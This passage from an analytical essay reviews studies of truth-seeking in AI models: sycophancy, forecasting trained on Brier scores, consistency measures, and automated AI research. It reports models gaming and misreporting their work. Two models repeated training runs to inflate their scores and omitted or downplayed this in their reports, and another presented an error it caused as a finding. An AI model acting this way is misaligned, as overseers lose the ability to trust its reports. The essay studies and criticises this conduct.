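| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | Scores from a debate between AI judges |
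| Caring too much about giving offence | The same judges |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judges |
| Confirmation bias | The Martingale Score |
| Sycophancy within the reasoning itself | Whether a model overlooks objections after the user backs a weak answer |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the model's other answers |
| Vagueness that nothing could refute | Whether an answer helps another model predict the results of web searches (this failed) |

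The judges' scores correlated at about 0.6 with human ratings on hard conceptual questions. This is close to the 0.58 correlation between two panels reviewing the same papers for a machine learning conference in 2021. The researchers do not know whether the agreement would hold if developers trained models to get high scores from the judges.

The measure of sycophancy bears most directly on the difference between honesty and truth-seeking. When a user expressed support for a false answer that was easy to justify, without giving a reason, models were less likely to mention considerations on the other side that were harder to think of. A model that flatters a user in its final answer may still know better. If it flatters the user while working out what to think, it may never reach the better answer, and its report will then be sincere. (The researchers could not rule out that the models thought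 of the objections and left them unwritten.)

Training a model to do better on one measure had no effect on another, or made it worse, about half the time. Training on other measures never made forecasts more accurate. The researchers also compared system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and found no correlation between how much a prompt helped with forecasting and how much it helped with reviewing papers. They conclude that truth-seeking is a cluster of separate traits.

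That may be right, but noisy measures would produce the same pattern. If two measures each track the same underlying trait only roughly, improvements on one will often not appear on the other. The comparison of prompts is especially weak evidence because the best and worst prompts differed by only 0.02 in forecasting Brier score, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

One training method did generalise widely. The researchers listed the considerations in a human answer and rewarded a model for the share it mentioned. Unlike training the model to imitate the answer, this reward didn't penalise it for raising points the human had missed or for reaching a different conclusion. The trained model improved a great deal on other subjects and measures, mostly by reasoning at much greater length. However, it got better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously at weighing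 them. The reward encourages this, because a model that lists everything relevant gets full marks whatever it concludes.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Forecasts can be checked, but only after the outcome is known. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on questions about future events, with the Brier score (lower is better) as the reward. Before any such training, the models in their comparison scored between 0.20 and 0.27, while a crowd of human forecasters scored 0.15.

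A Brier score combines three quantities:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + u(1 − u)

Here u is the share of events that happen, which the forecaster can't control. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. If half the events happen, the last term is 0.25, so a score of 0.15 means resolution exceeds calibration error by 0.10.

The training improved both calibration and resolution on new questions of the same kind. Fine-tuning on examples improved resolution less and made calibration worse. The researchers attribute the difference to the Brier score being a proper scoring rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss used in fine-tuning is also proper. But that loss depends only on how likely the model is to write the text "70%", whereas the Brier reward depends on the probability that the text expresses.

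Outside forecasting, the trained model became somewhat less inclined to put acceptability ahead of evidence, but the researchers report no general improvement. Training the model first to cover the relevant considerations and then on Brier reward worked poorly, although thinking of reasons and weighing them should complement each other. So the results don't show that rewarding accurate forecasts makes a model more truth-seeking in general. The model probably just learned to forecast and picked up some useful habits.

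### Whether imitation training targets truth

The study's measure of consistency, called mutual predictability, led its researchers to a claim about imitation training itself. A judge model reads a model's answers to all but one question, then assigns a probability to its answer to the remaining one. Roughly, consistency is the average of

log P_judge(answer i | question i, all the other questions and answers)

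This measure correlated surprisingly well with a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was strongest when the judge had only been pretrained, weaker when reinforcement learning had trained it to reason, and weakest when it was an ordinary chat model. Larger pretrained judges matched the ratings better than smaller ones, but larger judges of the other two kinds matched them worse. The researchers consider this consistent with the view that pretraining and reasoning training both target truth, while instruction-tuning (the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant) targets preference.

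The data don't support this reading well. LMArena ratings record human preferences, so if instruction-tuning targets preference, chat models should match them well. The effect of size doesn't fit well either, because larger reasoning judges did worse than smaller ones, as was true of the chat judges but not the pretrained ones.

A simpler explanation is that the measure relies on the probabilities the judge assigns to pieces of text. Pretraining rewards a model for accurate probabilities, and later training changes them for other purposes, as happened to GPT-4's calibration. Pretrained models would then be the best judges even if they were not truth-seeking. Consistency is also a doubtful stand-in for truth, since a model can be consistently wrong. The researchers did check that question type, answer length and answer style do not explain the correlation with LMArena. Testing the judges against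 forecasts whose outcomes are now known would be more informative.

### Open-ended research

Research involves many of these problems, because a researcher has to choose an idea, test it and interpret the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this that Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI, ran in autumn 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That technique was published too late for either model to have seen it.

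Sol's method seems to be copied from earlier techniques. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. The figure was 15% when the methods were compared at similar training times and gains outside the task were excluded. Fable's technique brought no improvement.

Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The models' written reasoning shows that both knew the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged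 the work those methods came from.

Epoch also gives models tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average and did worse on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

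A much larger experiment by Ahmad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks, and the agents wrote 936 studies. On their most popular subject, 20% of the agents' studies introduced something new, such as a method or a way of measuring, compared with 90% of human papers. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the human papers had all been accepted at leading conferences, which select for novelty. In a blinded comparison with ordinary human preprints, AI judges rated the agents' studies only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale, and about two points higher for rigour.

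### A missing aim or a missing skill

These models may not be trying to find out what is true, or they may be trying but not be good at it yet. If they lacked only skill, we would expect their mistakes to hurt their apparent results about as often as they helped, and the models to report the problems they knew about. A model that was pursuing credit instead would tend to make mistakes in its own favour.

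The repeated training runs look like attempts to get credit, as does GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on Epoch's invention task. Astra had probably seen the human method in training, since it searched the code for the method's name. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but left this out of its report. These are failures of honesty as well as truth-seeking, and better research skills might not fix them. However, the researchers had asked for a high-scoring technique, so the models may have taken the assignment too literally. Owen and Bye think it's unclear how much the repeated runs reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

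Other failures are hard to explain by a missing aim. Fable 5 fell short of the human result even when it had the full text of the human paper. Fable 5.1, which had probably learned the method in training, began to build it and gave up after several discouraging experiments. Success would have raised both models' scores, so even a model aiming only for a high score had reason to succeed. Fable 5.1 apparently couldn't tell a bad idea from a good one it had not yet got working. The agents in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment had similar trouble interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts reporting that a test had found no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed.

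What earned credit also affected what the agents looked for. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, James Evans (2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (the idea that there is no effect) unless asked. But when negative results earned as much credit as positive ones in the larger experiment, other agents cited negative results just as often, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Equal credit seems to have made the agents more likely to report negative results, but not good at interpreting them. Human approval might not be the right incentive either, because the scientists in the survey favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued likely ideas over novel ones.

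Lack of skill therefore seems to better explain why the models discovered so little, while lack of an aim seems to better explain how they reported it. A shortage of good checks could contribute to both problems, because developers have no easy way to reward sound judgement on such questions, and when they reward impressive results, they also reward overselling them.

Agents sometimes corrected themselves, which is the best evidence against a complete lack of concern for truth. In the first of the 35 laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication without being required to. Another agent, after a warning about faults in other submissions, checked its own and found that the test answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the agent withdrew the paper. These agents may have been imitating the good habits of human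 scientists, but a habit of correcting errors is valuable wherever it comes from, provided that it lasts when a correction means giving something up. In Epoch's invention task, an open correction would have erased both models' apparent gains, and neither model made one.
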